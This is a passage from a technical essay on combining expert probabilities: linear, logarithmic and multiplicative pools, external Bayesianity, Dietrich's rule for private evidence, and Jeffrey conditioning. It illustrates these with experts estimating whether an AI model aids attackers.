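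With three or more worlds, pooling first can give H a lower probability than updating first, even though the evidence supports H. Suppose one expert gives phishing a probability of 0.85 and malware 0.05, and another gives phishing zero and malware 0.3. The evaluation that tests only malware comes back positive. The first expert's posterior for H is higher, at 0.926 against 0.774, but that expert gave the result a probability of only 0.135, against 0.31 for the second. Pooling first therefore puts more weight on the second expert and gives 0.820, while updating first gives 0.850.

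Real forecasts can show whether the covariance is positive or negative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament for domain experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The domain experts also gave a higher probability, 9% against 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030.

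If the two groups start with equal weights, pooling first and then updating on the medal result raises the domain experts' weight from 0.5 to 0.789. Even if neither group revises its forecast about general intelligence, this change in weights raises the average from 5% to 7.3%. Updating first would leave the average at 5%.

Over a wider set of questions, the covariance may be close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 resolved questions, including some on bioweapons and renewable energy, and found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. Reweighting participants by this kind of evidence would hardly change a pooled estimate of those risks. The result is only a rough guide to the gap between pooling before and after updating, because an accuracy score is not a predictive probability and participants stated their beliefs about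 long-term risks before the questions were resolved.

### When the two orders agree

Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, writes that the two orders give different results except in trivial cases, such as when one expert has all the weight or all the experts have the same distribution. The covariance formula shows that the two orders can also give the same result when the experts disagree strongly. If all the experts gave the evidence the same predictive probability, the new weights equal the old ones, and both orders give the same probability for every event. Yang builds a weaker version of external Bayesianity on this case.

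An expert's prior and the shared likelihoods determine the probability that expert gives the evidence. If H is a yes/no hypothesis, two experts with different priors will therefore give different probabilities to any evidence that bears on H. With three possible worlds, they can disagree about H and still give the evidence the same probability.

Suppose that Experts A and B still give H probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, but both give malware 0.01. The rest of each expert's probability for H is on phishing:

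| | Phishing | Malware | Neither | Predictive probability | Posterior for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.533 |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.107 | 0.084 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.107 | 0.308 |

The malware evaluation comes back positive, a result with likelihood 0.8 for malware and 0.1 otherwise. Both experts gave this result a probability of 0.107, so neither gains weight, and averaging their posteriors gives 0.308, the same as updating the pool. The experts' probabilities for H are the same as in the running example, where the two orders differed by 0.223, so an assessor who asked only about H could not tell the two cases apart.

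The orders can also agree when the predictive probabilities differ, as long as these are unrelated to the posteriors. Suppose that one expert gives malware a probability of 0.1 and phishing 0.05, while another gives malware 0.02 and phishing 0.41. After the positive evaluation, both give H a probability of 0.5, although the first gave the result a probability of 0.17 and the second only 0.114. Any weighted average of two equal numbers is the same, so the pooled probability of H is 0.5 in either order. The orders can still differ on other events. The experts disagree about malware after updating, and its pooled probability is 0.338 if the assessor pools first and 0.305 if the experts update first.

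### When the world itself changes

Leitgeb's solution keeps the linear pool and its weights but replaces Bayes' rule with general imaging. Imaging moves a fixed share of each world's probability to other worlds, and the shares are the same for every expert. It never divides by a number that differs between experts, so the order makes no difference. A theorem Peter Gärdenfors published in 1982 implies that imaging is the only updating method that gives the same result before or after linear pooling, whatever the weights.

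Leitgeb suggests imaging suits news that the world has changed, while Bayes' rule suits new information about a world that has stayed the same. On this view, Bayes' rule applies to an evaluation result, which gives information about abilities the model already had, and imaging applies to a patch, which changes the model. Suppose both experts think a patch has a 40% chance of removing whatever help the model gives to attackers. Expert A's probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and Expert B's from 0.02 to 0.012, for an average of 0.156. Pooling first gives the same result, since 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.156.

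The logarithmic pool now gives 0.075 if the assessor pools before allowing for the patch and 0.067 if the experts allow for it first. Stewart and Ojea Quintana conclude that a pool that produces a single distribution handles both kinds of news consistently only if it copies one expert.

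## Must a rational group get the same answer in both orders?

A linear pool gives 0.738 or 0.515 for the same two experts and the same evaluation, depending on whether pooling or updating comes first. Some authors think this rules out the linear pool, because dependence on order leaves the group open to manipulation or makes it irrational. Others think the order should sometimes matter, because an assessor who updates first can lose information about how good the experts are.

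### Controlling the timing

Dietrich and List argue that if the order matters, anyone who controls when evidence comes out can influence the group's opinion. They cite the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who gave examples in 1968 of people strategically holding back information. Such a person may only want to improve the group's opinion.

With two pieces of evidence, the effect can be larger than in the running example. Suppose the AI model has had one positive and one negative evaluation result, and the two are independent given whether H is true. The positive result multiplies the odds of H by 8, and the negative one multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. The developer chooses which results to publish before the assessor interviews the experts. The experts' answers reflect the published results, and the assessor updates the pool on any results published later.

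| Published before the interviews | Published after | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | 0.338 | 0.203 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.191 | 0.203 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.451 | 0.203 |
| Neither | Both | 0.384 | 0.203 |

A developer who wants a low figure can get 0.191 by publishing the bad news early and the good news late, while a critic of the company could get 0.451 with the opposite schedule. The logarithmic pool gives 0.203 with either schedule.

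However, the manipulation works only if the assessor discards the individual answers or doesn't know which results the experts had seen. If the experts update on the common likelihood, an assessor with good records can add a result to an expert's answer by multiplying the expert's odds by the result's likelihood ratio, or remove it by dividing. Averaging the fully updated answers then gives 0.338 under all four schedules. Reconstructing the priors and pooling them before updating always gives 0.384.

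A fixed procedure prevents the manipulation, but the assessor still has to choose between 0.338 and 0.384. Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest that avoiding this kind of choice may be the least controversial reason to want a pool that gives the same result in either order.

### The group as a single agent

A more ambitious argument treats the group as an agent with its own beliefs. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, starts from three assumptions:

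- The group has probabilities, as an individual does.
- It revises them by Bayes' rule when its members learn something.
- At any time, a fixed pooling rule determines the group's probabilities from the ones its members hold at that time.

Suppose every member learns the evaluation result. Under the pooling rule, the group's new probability is the pool of the members' posteriors, and under Bayes' rule it is the updated pool of their priors. The group can't have two different probabilities for H, so the two results must be equal. Dietrich concludes that this requirement is "a death penalty for the averaging rule" for anyone who accepts Bayesian reasoning.

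Yang reports that Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018) made the same requirement the central assumption in a model of social learning, and that it led them to the logarithmic pool.

Russell and his co-authors defend the requirement with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a group considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. The following Dutch book uses the running example and works against a group that always averages its members' current probabilities.

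Before the evaluation, the group's linear pool gives H a probability of 0.738 conditional on a positive result. The group therefore considers $73.76 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true and refunds the price if the result is negative. The pool also gives a positive result a probability of 0.282, so $6.29 is a fair price for a second ticket that pays $22.30 if the result is positive. The group buys both tickets from a bookie.

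If the result is negative, the bookie refunds the first ticket and the second pays nothing, so the group loses the $6.29 it paid for the second. If the result is positive, the second ticket pays $22.30. But the group now averages its members' posteriors and values the first ticket at only $51.46. It sells the ticket back at that price, losing $22.30. This loss cancels the second ticket's payout, so the group has again lost $6.29.

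This group loses because it sets its first price by updating the pool and its last price by averaging the posteriors. If it had pooled once and then updated the pool, it would have valued the first ticket at $73.76 throughout, and the bookie could not have exploited it. The Dutch book therefore counts against linear pools whose weights never change. A group can avoid it by dropping Dietrich's assumption that its probabilities depend only on its members' current opinions, and letting its weights also depend on their earlier ones.

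Most expert panels don't bet, but the same inconsistency could matter in court. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine a company whose product injured people. Its board is liable if the board's collective probability that this would happen was above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, a board with the opinions of Experts A and B is liable if we pool first but not if we update first. Even when both figures are above the threshold, the board seems to deserve a harsher penalty for the higher one. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that this arbitrariness could undermine the claim that the board is liable at all.

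One objection to treating a group this way is that, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana note, pooling to a single distribution can give the group an opinion that none of its members endorse. For example, neither Expert A nor Expert B thinks that H has a probability of 0.26. Bayes' rule is a rule for revising beliefs, so if nobody believes the pooled figure, it isn't clear who is being irrational when that figure changes in some other way.

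One can say that a company board itself holds the belief, since it acts as one body and is responsible for what it does. This is less plausible for experts who answer an assessor's questions separately and never make a decision together. Whether the two orders must agree then depends on how the assessor uses the pooled figure. If the assessor adopts 0.26 as their own probability and accepts the likelihoods, Bayes' rule requires them to move to 0.738. If 0.26 only summarises what the experts thought in March, then 0.515 summarises what they think in June, and the two figures are consistent. But a summary of opinions isn't automatically a probability that the assessor should act on.

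### When the evidence discredits an expert

Yang rejects the requirement and illustrates his reason with the disease outbreak example. A decision maker who knows the original forecasts can see that Alice gave an outbreak a probability of only 0.1, while Bob was certain of one, and so has a reason to trust Alice less. Someone who sees only the experts' updated opinions doesn't know this. Yang argues that the two orders needn't lead to the same answer because they give the decision maker different information.

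Yang's forecasts contain zeros that leave the logarithmic pool with no possible worlds. Changing them slightly allows us to compare the two pools:

| | No outbreak | Mild | Severe | Probability of an outbreak | Severe, given an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With equal weights, the linear pool gives a severe outbreak a probability of 0.908 if we pool first and 0.504 if we update first. The logarithmic pool gives 0.760 in either order.

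The logarithmic figure doesn't include any credit for Bob's forecast. Once they know there is an outbreak, Alice thinks it is 100 times more likely to be mild than severe, and Bob thinks it is 998 times more likely to be severe than mild. The geometric average of these odds is about 3.2 to 1 in favour of severe, because Bob's opinion is more extreme than Alice's.

Suppose Bob had given "mild" 0.0099 and "severe" 0.9891. He would have been just as confident that there was an outbreak, but his odds for "severe" over "mild" would be about 100 to 1, as strong as Alice's odds for "mild" over "severe". The logarithmic pool would then give "severe" 0.5, while pooling first with the linear pool would still give it 0.900. The logarithmic pool's original figure of 0.760 also depends on how we replaced the zeros. With Bob's original probabilities, it would be 0.091 if Alice had given "severe" a probability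 of one in a million.

Elkin and Pettigrew have a similar example about a horse called Sugar. Daniel and Fang are equally expert, but Daniel thinks Sugar probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks she probably didn't. They then learn that she won. Elkin and Pettigrew think it is natural to give Daniel more weight when pooling their forecasts for today's race. A linear pool does this automatically. If Daniel had given her a 0.9 probability of winning yesterday and Fang had given her 0.3, Daniel's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

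These examples show that an assessor may have good reason to change the weights, but not that the linear pool changes them by the right amount. In Yang's example, a single observation raises Bob's weight from 0.5 to 0.908. Alice might have been unlucky, since events with a probability of 0.1 do happen, and her view of the outbreak's severity could rest on different knowledge from her view of whether there is one. How well an expert's accuracy on one question predicts their accuracy on another is an empirical matter. An assessor who updates first can also record what each expert expected and then adjust the weights deliberately.

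### Yang's weaker requirement

Yang proposes requiring the same answer in both orders only when the experts agree on the probability of every world that the evidence rules out. For example, Alice and Bob might both give "no outbreak" a probability of 0.3 and disagree only about how severe an outbreak would be. They would then both give an outbreak 0.7, so learning that there is one would give us no evidence about which of them is the better forecaster.

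He combines this with three conditions on how a decision maker uses the experts' probabilities:

- If every expert's probabilities favour one option over another, the decision maker should agree. This is a version of the Pareto principle.
- If the experts change their minds and all expect an option to turn out better than before, the decision maker shouldn't value it less. Yang calls this monotonicity.
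- A choice between two options shouldn't depend on what happens in worlds where both have the same outcome. This is the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle.

Linear pools are the only rules that satisfy the weaker requirement and all three conditions. If we instead require the same answer in both orders for all evidence that rules out worlds, the first two conditions alone leave only dictatorships, which always copy the same expert. This result requires at least four worlds.

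### Unanimous experts

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in both orders without copying one expert, so it must break one of Yang's conditions. An example from Elkin and Pettigrew shows that it breaks the Pareto principle. Rodrigo gives heavy rain a probability of 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives no rain a probability of about 0.515, although both experts give it 0.5.

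Suppose someone offers to sell Rodrigo and Stefan, for $51, a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't rain. Each thinks the ticket is worth $50 and would turn it down. At the pooled probability, the ticket is worth about $51.47, so a group that relied on the pool would buy it.

Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of three donors who want to recommend charities and who agree about what makes an outcome good, but not about how likely each outcome is. Suppose all three expect one charity to do more good than another. A linear pool will always rank the two charities the same way the donors do, but a theorem that Philippe Mongin published in 1995 implies that any other pool that produces a single distribution will reverse the ranking in some cases.

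Linear pools lose this advantage when people want different things. Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist film. Jasper likes documentaries and thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it is one, while Kamal likes heist films and thinks there is a 3/4 chance that it is a heist film. Each gives the kind he likes a value of 3, the other kind −5 and staying at home 0, so each expects a value of 1 from going. If they average their probabilities, each kind of film has a probability of 1/2. Going then has an expected value of −1 for both of them, so the group stays at home even though each of them would rather go.

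The Pareto principle is also debatable when experts agree for incompatible reasons. Yang imagines a buyer considering an antique. Some experts are certain it is good in one way, and the others are certain it is good in another. All of them recommend buying it, but the buyer might reasonably worry that experts who contradict each other so badly don't know much about antiques.

The logarithmic pool responds to such disagreement. Suppose one expert assigns probability 0.98 to the first kind of good antique, 0.01 to the second kind and 0.01 to a bad antique, and another expert swaps the first two figures. The linear pool gives a bad antique 0.01, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.048, more than either expert does. This is a sensible precaution if the disagreement makes the experts less credible on the point they agree about, and otherwise it is an error.

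### Who writes the list of worlds

The rain example also shows the conflict between external Bayesianity and marginalisation. A pool is consistent under marginalisation if merging worlds before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. The logarithmic pool gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5 if Rodrigo and Stefan merge heavy and light rain before pooling, but 0.515 if they merge them afterwards.

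Dietrich and List report a proof by the statistician Kevin McConway that a pooling rule is consistent under marginalisation exactly when each event's pooled probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. If there are more than two worlds and the rule must adopt any distribution that all the experts share, only linear pools meet this condition, and a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it copies one expert.

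They argue for marginalisation much as they argue for external Bayesianity. Without marginalisation, someone who controls the agenda can influence the result, and might change the probability of snow by adding hail to the list. In the running example, splitting H into phishing and malware lowered its pooled probability from 0.125 to 0.092.

Splitting "H is false" has the opposite effect. Suppose we split it into attackers ignoring the model and attackers using it without benefit. If Expert A gives these cases probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and Expert B gives them 0.1 and 0.88, the logarithmic pool raises the probability of H from 0.125 to 0.168. A developer could therefore lower the pooled probability of H by asking for more detail about the ways the model might be dangerous, and a critic could raise it by asking for more detail about the ways it might be harmless.

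People can't influence the result of a logarithmic pool through the timing of evidence, but they can through the list of worlds. The reverse is true of a linear pool. An assessor can limit either problem by fixing the procedure in advance. For a logarithmic pool, that means settling the list of worlds before interviewing the experts.

Dietrich and List also doubt that marginalisation is always desirable. They see no reason why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities the experts give to that combination, and not also on those they give to snow and wind separately.

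### Keeping every expert's distribution

Stewart and Ojea Quintana avoid these conflicts by keeping the set of all weighted averages of the experts' distributions. Updating then moves the range for H from 0.02–0.5 to 0.140–0.889, whether the group pools before or after it updates. They interpret the set as the group suspending judgement: it rules out the distributions outside the set and doesn't commit to any inside it.

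This set is both externally Bayesian and consistent under marginalisation. A pool that produces a single distribution cannot be both unless it copies one expert's distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider a smaller set, containing only the experts' own distributions. Some expert believes each distribution in this smaller set, so it avoids the objection that a pooled probability is nobody's belief. It also avoids Kyburg and Pittarelli's complaint that averaging can make independent events look related.

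The disadvantage is that a set can leave a decision open, as it did for the company's extra safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $6 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if H is true, so they are worth buying if the probability of H is above 0.6. Before the evaluation, every probability in the range is below 0.6, so not buying them is better under all of them. Afterwards, the expected result of buying them ranges from a net loss of $4.6 million to a net gain of $2.9 million.

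Elkin and Pettigrew describe two rules for such cases. Maximality rejects an option only if one other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set. After the evaluation, it allows the company to buy the safeguards or not. Gamma-maximin picks the option whose worst expected result is the least bad. Buying costs $6 million whatever the probability of H, while not buying could have an expected cost of up to $8.9 million, so the company buys them.

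Gamma-maximin does give an answer, but only because of Expert A. Expert B's opinion would make no difference even if it were much lower. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that an expert who knows the group will keep every opinion could deliberately submit an extreme one, stretching the range to something like 0.01–0.99. The set has no weights, so the assessor can't reduce that expert's influence without excluding them completely.

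A range also doesn't show how much each expert knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests splitting an expert's confidence into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 0.25 could mean 0.25 for the first part, 0.75 for the second and 0 for ignorance, or it could mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert with the first set of figures thinks there is strong evidence against a catastrophe, while an expert with the second thinks there is hardly any evidence either way. Expert B's 0.02 could be ambiguous in the same way, and the assessor couldn't resolve the ambiguity by keeping it in a set with Expert A's 0.5.

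An assessor could narrow the range by ruling out extreme weights, for example by keeping Expert A's weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Yang shows that his weaker requirement leads to rules with a fixed set of weights like this one if the decision maker dislikes uncertainty about which expert to trust. But the two orders then give different ranges again. After the positive evaluation, the probability of H is 0.566–0.831 if the assessor pools first and 0.327–0.702 if the experts update first. The ranges differ because updating the pools shifts the weights, and they match only if the set already includes every possible weight.

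## Private evidence and disputed evidence

So far, both experts have seen the evaluation result and agreed that its likelihood ratio is 8. Experts on a real panel often have different information, and they may disagree about how strong the evidence from a test is. In either case, an externally Bayesian pool can lose evidence, and the obvious fix can count the same evidence twice.

### When each expert knows something different

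Suppose two experts each start with a probability of 0.5 for H. One then interviews people who sell hacking tools, and the other watches novices attempt the attack with the model's help. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the two are independent given whether H is true. Each expert's odds rise from 1 to 4, so each gives H a probability of 0.8.

The linear and logarithmic pools of 0.8 and 0.8 are both 0.8, whatever the weights. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.941.

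Dietrich and List distinguish experts who share the same information from experts whose information is private. If two experts have the same information and both give H a probability of 0.8, they interpret it alike, and the group has no reason to give any other figure. If their information is private, each has found support for H that the other doesn't know about, so the group should be more confident than either of them. In their example, every member of a climate panel has private evidence that raises a probability from a low prior to 0.9, so the group's probability should be above 0.9.

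The size and direction of the group's update should depend on the experts' prior probabilities. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, calculates the group's probability for two experts who both say 0.75. If their shared prior was 0.5, the result is 0.9. If it was 0.75, neither expert has learned anything that bears on the question, and the result is 0.75. If it was 0.9, both have found evidence against the hypothesis, and the result is 0.5.

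A pool that uses only the experts' current opinions can't tell these cases apart. Dietrich's rule therefore asks each expert for a prior as well:

$$P(\omega) = c\,p(\omega) \times \frac{P_1(\omega)}{p_1(\omega)} \times \dots \times \frac{P_n(\omega)}{p_n(\omega)}$$

Here pᵢ is expert i's prior, Pᵢ is their opinion after seeing the private evidence, p is the group's prior and c rescales the result. By Bayes' rule, each fraction is proportional to the likelihood of that expert's private evidence, so the formula updates the group's prior on all the experts' private evidence. In the example, the group's odds are 1 × 4 × 4, or 16. The experts don't have to describe their evidence, which may be confidential or too complicated to explain.

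The rule's two main assumptions are that the group accepts each expert's reading of evidence only that expert has seen, and that the pieces of evidence are independent given the true hypothesis. Koliander and colleagues describe a use in statistics where the second assumption is often reasonable. When a data set is too large to analyse at once, statisticians can split it, compute a posterior from each part and multiply the posteriors.

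### Multiplicative pools

If the experts share a prior and the assessor treats it as fixed, Dietrich's rule becomes a multiplicative pool, the product of the experts' probabilities times a fixed calibrating factor. With n experts and prior p, the factor is proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Each expert's opinion already includes the prior, so multiplying n opinions counts it n times, and the factor removes all but one. If the prior was the same for every world, as in the example, the factor is constant and we can ignore it.

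Dietrich and List define a counterpart of external Bayesianity for private evidence. A pool F is individualwise Bayesian if

$$F(P_1, \dots, P_i^L, \dots, P_n) = F(P_1, \dots, P_n)^L$$

for every expert i and every likelihood function L. On the left, one expert learns something and the others don't. On the right, the group pools its opinions and then learns the same thing. They defend this property, like external Bayesianity, as a protection against manipulation through timing.

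They prove that multiplicative pools are the only ones with this property, as long as every expert gives every world a positive probability. Multiplicative pools have it because multiplying one expert's probabilities by L multiplies the product by L.

To prove that only multiplicative pools satisfy individualwise Bayesianity, we start with experts who all give every world the same probability, and call their pooled opinion P₀. Suppose the first expert's real opinion is P₁. Updating a uniform distribution on a likelihood function with the same values as P₁ gives P₁, so we can treat P₁ as the result of the first expert updating on private evidence. Individualwise Bayesianity then requires the new pooled opinion to be P₀ updated on the same likelihood function, so it is proportional to P₀P₁. Doing the same for the second expert gives a pooled opinion proportional to P₀P₁P₂, and after all n experts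 we have a multiplicative pool with P₀ as its calibrating factor.

Unlike the uniqueness theorems for the logarithmic pool, this proof needs no world-by-world condition.

A pool of two or more experts' current opinions cannot be both individualwise Bayesian and externally Bayesian. If all n experts update on the same L, an individualwise Bayesian pool updates n times on L, while an externally Bayesian pool updates on it once.

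### Counting one result twice

An assessor who knows that Experts A and B have separate sources might switch to the multiplicative pool. With a constant calibrating factor, their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 give odds of 1 × 1/49, or a pooled probability of 0.02. Updating the pool on the positive evaluation raises the odds to 8/49, or a probability of 0.140.

If the experts update first, their odds are 8 and 8/49. The product of these odds is 64/49, a probability of 0.566. The assessor has counted a single evaluation as two independent ones, with a combined likelihood ratio of 64. With nine experts, the ratio would be 8 to the ninth power, about 134 million.

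This mistake is easy to make because the multiplicative pool may have been the right choice for the experts' first answers. The pool is the wrong choice when the experts revise those answers in light of something they have all read.

Dietrich's rule avoids the problem by treating a public result as part of everyone's prior. Suppose the two experts who both said 0.8 now learn of a negative evaluation with a likelihood ratio of 0.222. Each expert's odds fall from 4 to 0.889, a probability of 0.471. Multiplying their odds gives 0.790, a probability of 0.441. But the public result alone would also have lowered the shared prior odds from 1 to 0.222, so the rule divides 0.790 by 0.222, which gives odds of 3.56, a probability of 0.780. This is correct because it equals the experts' original combined odds of 16 updated once on the negative result.

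When the experts have different priors, the group must pool those too. Dietrich shows that the rule handles both public and private evidence correctly if and only if the pool it uses for the priors is externally Bayesian. The logarithmic pool is therefore still useful for pooling the priors, since they reflect only shared information.

Suppose that Expert A sees the positive evaluation and Expert B doesn't. Their probabilities are then 0.889 and 0.02, and their logarithmic pool is 0.288. Dietrich's rule pools the priors to get odds of 1/7, then multiplies them by A's likelihood ratio of 8, for a probability of 0.533, the same as if both experts had seen the result. The plain logarithmic pool is lower because only A updated and A has half the weight, which reduces the ratio of 8 to its square root, 2.83.

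### What did the experts start from?

The main difficulty with Dietrich's rule is that someone has to know the priors. The 0.5 and 0.02 in the running example are priors relative to the evaluation, but each expert formed them from years of experience that the other may not share.

If Experts A and B once agreed on the probability of H and then diverged because they had different private evidence, the pooled probability depends on where they started. If they started at 0.5, it is 0.02. If they started at 0.125, it is 0.125, the same as the logarithmic pool gives. If they started at 0.02, only Expert A has learned anything, and it is 0.5. A higher starting point gives a lower pooled probability because it means the experts' evidence was less favourable to H.

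Dietrich discusses a view he attributes to the economist John Harsanyi, that rational people disagree only because they have different information. On that view, they always share a starting point, though nobody remembers it. Dietrich argues that people can also interpret the same information differently. If he is right, the gap between 0.5 and 0.02 may come partly from different judgements, which the assessor should average, and partly from different information, which the assessor should combine. The two probabilities alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each. To help separate them, an assessor can give everyone the same briefing, record their probabilities, and record them again after they have drawn on their own sources.

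### Evidence that some experts share

On most panels, the experts share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose three experts start at 0.5 and all end at 0.8. The first two have read the same unpublished report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the third has separate evidence of the same strength. Multiplying their odds gives 64, a probability of 0.985, but this counts the report twice. Counting it once gives the correct odds of 16, a probability of 0.941.

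Dietrich proves that, when the underlying observations are independent, information held by some but not all members always makes their evidence positively correlated under at least one hypothesis. He gives the example of a jury in which one juror heard the first witness, another heard the second, and a third heard both. The remedy is to divide out whatever a subgroup shares, just as the multiplicative pool divides out the prior. In the example with the unpublished report, the first two experts would state their odds based on the report alone, which are 4. Multiplying the two experts' own odds and dividing by the odds from the report gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, and the third expert's evidence brings the odds to 16.

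This works only if there are few overlaps. Nine experts can form 511 subgroups, counting individuals and the whole panel, and in the worst case every subgroup would have to supply an opinion. If the only overlaps on a climate panel are within, say, the physicists, the biologists and the meteorologists, only three extra opinions are needed, one from each group, plus one from the whole panel.

A simpler solution is for experts to tell each other what they know before giving their final answers. If the two experts with private evidence did this, each would move to 0.941 and the logarithmic pool would give the correct probability. The online discussion in the SaferAI study gave experts a chance to do this, though discussion can also lead people to copy each other's estimates without exchanging evidence.

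Experts' evidence can also be correlated when they have seen different things. Two experts might run separate trials with the same flawed instructions, so that if one trial is misleading, the other probably is too. Dietrich and List note that individualwise Bayesianity is no longer compelling here, because multiplying the two trials' likelihoods doesn't give their combined strength.

### When experts read the same result differently

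Now suppose both experts see the positive evaluation, but Expert B thinks the test is too easy to pass. Expert A still thinks a positive result has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false. Expert B agrees on the 0.8 but thinks the probability is 0.4 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8 for A and 2 for B.

Expert A's odds rise from 1 to 8, and Expert B's rise from 1/49 to 2/49, which is a probability of 0.039. The logarithmic pool of these posteriors has odds equal to the square root of 16/49, which is 4/7, or a probability of 0.364. The pooled prior had odds of 1/7, so the pooled odds have quadrupled, as they would after one result with a likelihood ratio of 4, the geometric mean of 8 and 2.

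The algebra is the same as in the proof for a common likelihood, except that each expert has a separate likelihood function Lᵢ:

$$\prod_i \big(P_i(\omega)\,L_i(\omega)\big)^{w_i} = \prod_i P_i(\omega)^{w_i} \times \prod_i L_i(\omega)^{w_i}$$

The last product is the weighted geometric mean of the experts' likelihoods. If the experts all agree on L and the weights sum to one, the product equals L, which gives external Bayesianity as a special case.

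Koliander and colleagues' axiom for this, generalised Bayesianity, requires that pooling the experts' updated opinions give the same result as updating the pooled prior on a single "fused" likelihood. The fused likelihood may depend on the experts' likelihoods but not on their opinions about H. Logarithmic and multiplicative pools both satisfy the axiom. For a multiplicative pool, the fused likelihood is the product of the experts' likelihoods, so the likelihood ratio here would be 16.

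The linear pool doesn't satisfy it. Averaging the posteriors 0.889 and 0.039 gives 0.464, which is equivalent to updating the pooled prior of 0.26 with a likelihood ratio of 2.46. If we swap the priors, so that the expert who trusts the test starts at 0.02 and the doubter at 0.5, the pooled prior is still 0.26, but the effective ratio falls to 1.93, lower than either expert's ratio. Because the effective ratio changes with the priors, nobody could choose a fused ratio for a linear pool without knowing them.

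An assessor who pools first has to choose a likelihood ratio, and will probably take it from the evaluators' published error rates. A ratio of 8 raises the pooled probability from 0.125 to 0.533 but ignores Expert B's doubts about the test, while a ratio of 2 raises it only to 0.222 and ignores Expert A's confidence in the test. Either calculation looks like a routine use of Bayes' rule, and the final report needn't mention that an expert objected. The assessor has to ask each expert for a likelihood ratio as well as a probability to avoid silently overruling one of them.

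The geometric mean of 4 is a compromise that neither expert believes, and it is only as good as the weights used to calculate it. A logarithmic pool gives each expert a single weight, which applies to both their opinion of H and their reading of the test. But Expert B might know a lot about testing and little about attacks. In that case, an assessor could update the pooled prior with a ratio closer to 2. This would also partly overrule Expert A, but the assessor would have to state and defend the choice.

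A disputed result can be mistaken for two private ones. If Experts A and B had seen different, independent results, with ratios of 8 and 2, Dietrich's rule would multiply the pooled prior odds by 16 and give a probability of 0.696. Their priors and posteriors would be the same as when they disagreed about a single result, when the pooled probability was 0.364. Choosing the right figure therefore requires a record of what each expert saw.

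### When the evidence itself is uncertain

Sometimes the experts don't know for certain what the result was. A newspaper might report, citing an unnamed source, that the evaluation came back positive. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, known as Jeffrey conditioning, covers such cases. If E is the event that the result was positive, and P′ stands for probabilities after the news, then

$$P'(H) = P'(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P'(\text{not-}E)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

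The news changes the probability of E, but not the probability of H given E or given not-E. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) gives the general definition, which replaces E and not-E with any list of mutually exclusive events that cover every possibility. If P′(E) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Experts can agree about uncertain evidence in two ways. One is to agree on its strength. Suppose Experts A and B both accept the original likelihoods for the evaluation and think the newspaper story is nine times as probable if the result was positive as if it was negative. The story raises Expert A's probability of a positive result from 0.45 to 0.880 and Expert B's from 0.114 to 0.537. Their probabilities for H become 0.804 and 0.077, respectively.

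The assessor now pools the experts' probabilities over four worlds, one for each combination of H (true or false) and the result (positive or negative). The logarithmic pool gives H a probability of 0.370, whether the assessor pools before or after updating on the story.

The other way is to agree on the resulting probability. Suppose the evaluators announce that they are 90% confident the result was positive, and both experts defer to them and adopt 0.9. Their probabilities for H become 0.818 and 0.127. If the assessor pools these updated opinions over the same four worlds, the probability of H is 0.465. If the assessor pools first and then sets the probability of a positive result to 0.9, the probability of H is 0.483.

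Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, proves that a pooling method for discrete distributions is externally Bayesian exactly when pooling before or after Jeffrey conditioning gives the same result, with the new information expressed as certain ratios of new odds to old odds. The theorem does not cover updates that specify the new probabilities of the events.

Jeffrey conditioning multiplies the probability of every world in which E is true by one number, and the probability of every world in which E is false by another. These multipliers work like a likelihood function. If the experts agree on the ratio between them, they have a common likelihood, so every externally Bayesian pool gives the same answer whether the experts pool before or after updating. The converse holds because putting each world in an event of its own turns any update on a common likelihood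 into a case of Jeffrey conditioning.

Experts who agree on the resulting probability generally don't share a likelihood. To reach 0.9, Expert A had to multiply the odds of a positive result by 11 and Expert B by about 70, so in effect they treated the announcement as evidence of different strengths. The logarithmic pool combines the two ratios into 27.7, which leaves the pooled probability of a positive result at 0.865, although both experts say 0.9. An assessor who wants to keep the 0.9 has to pool before updating.

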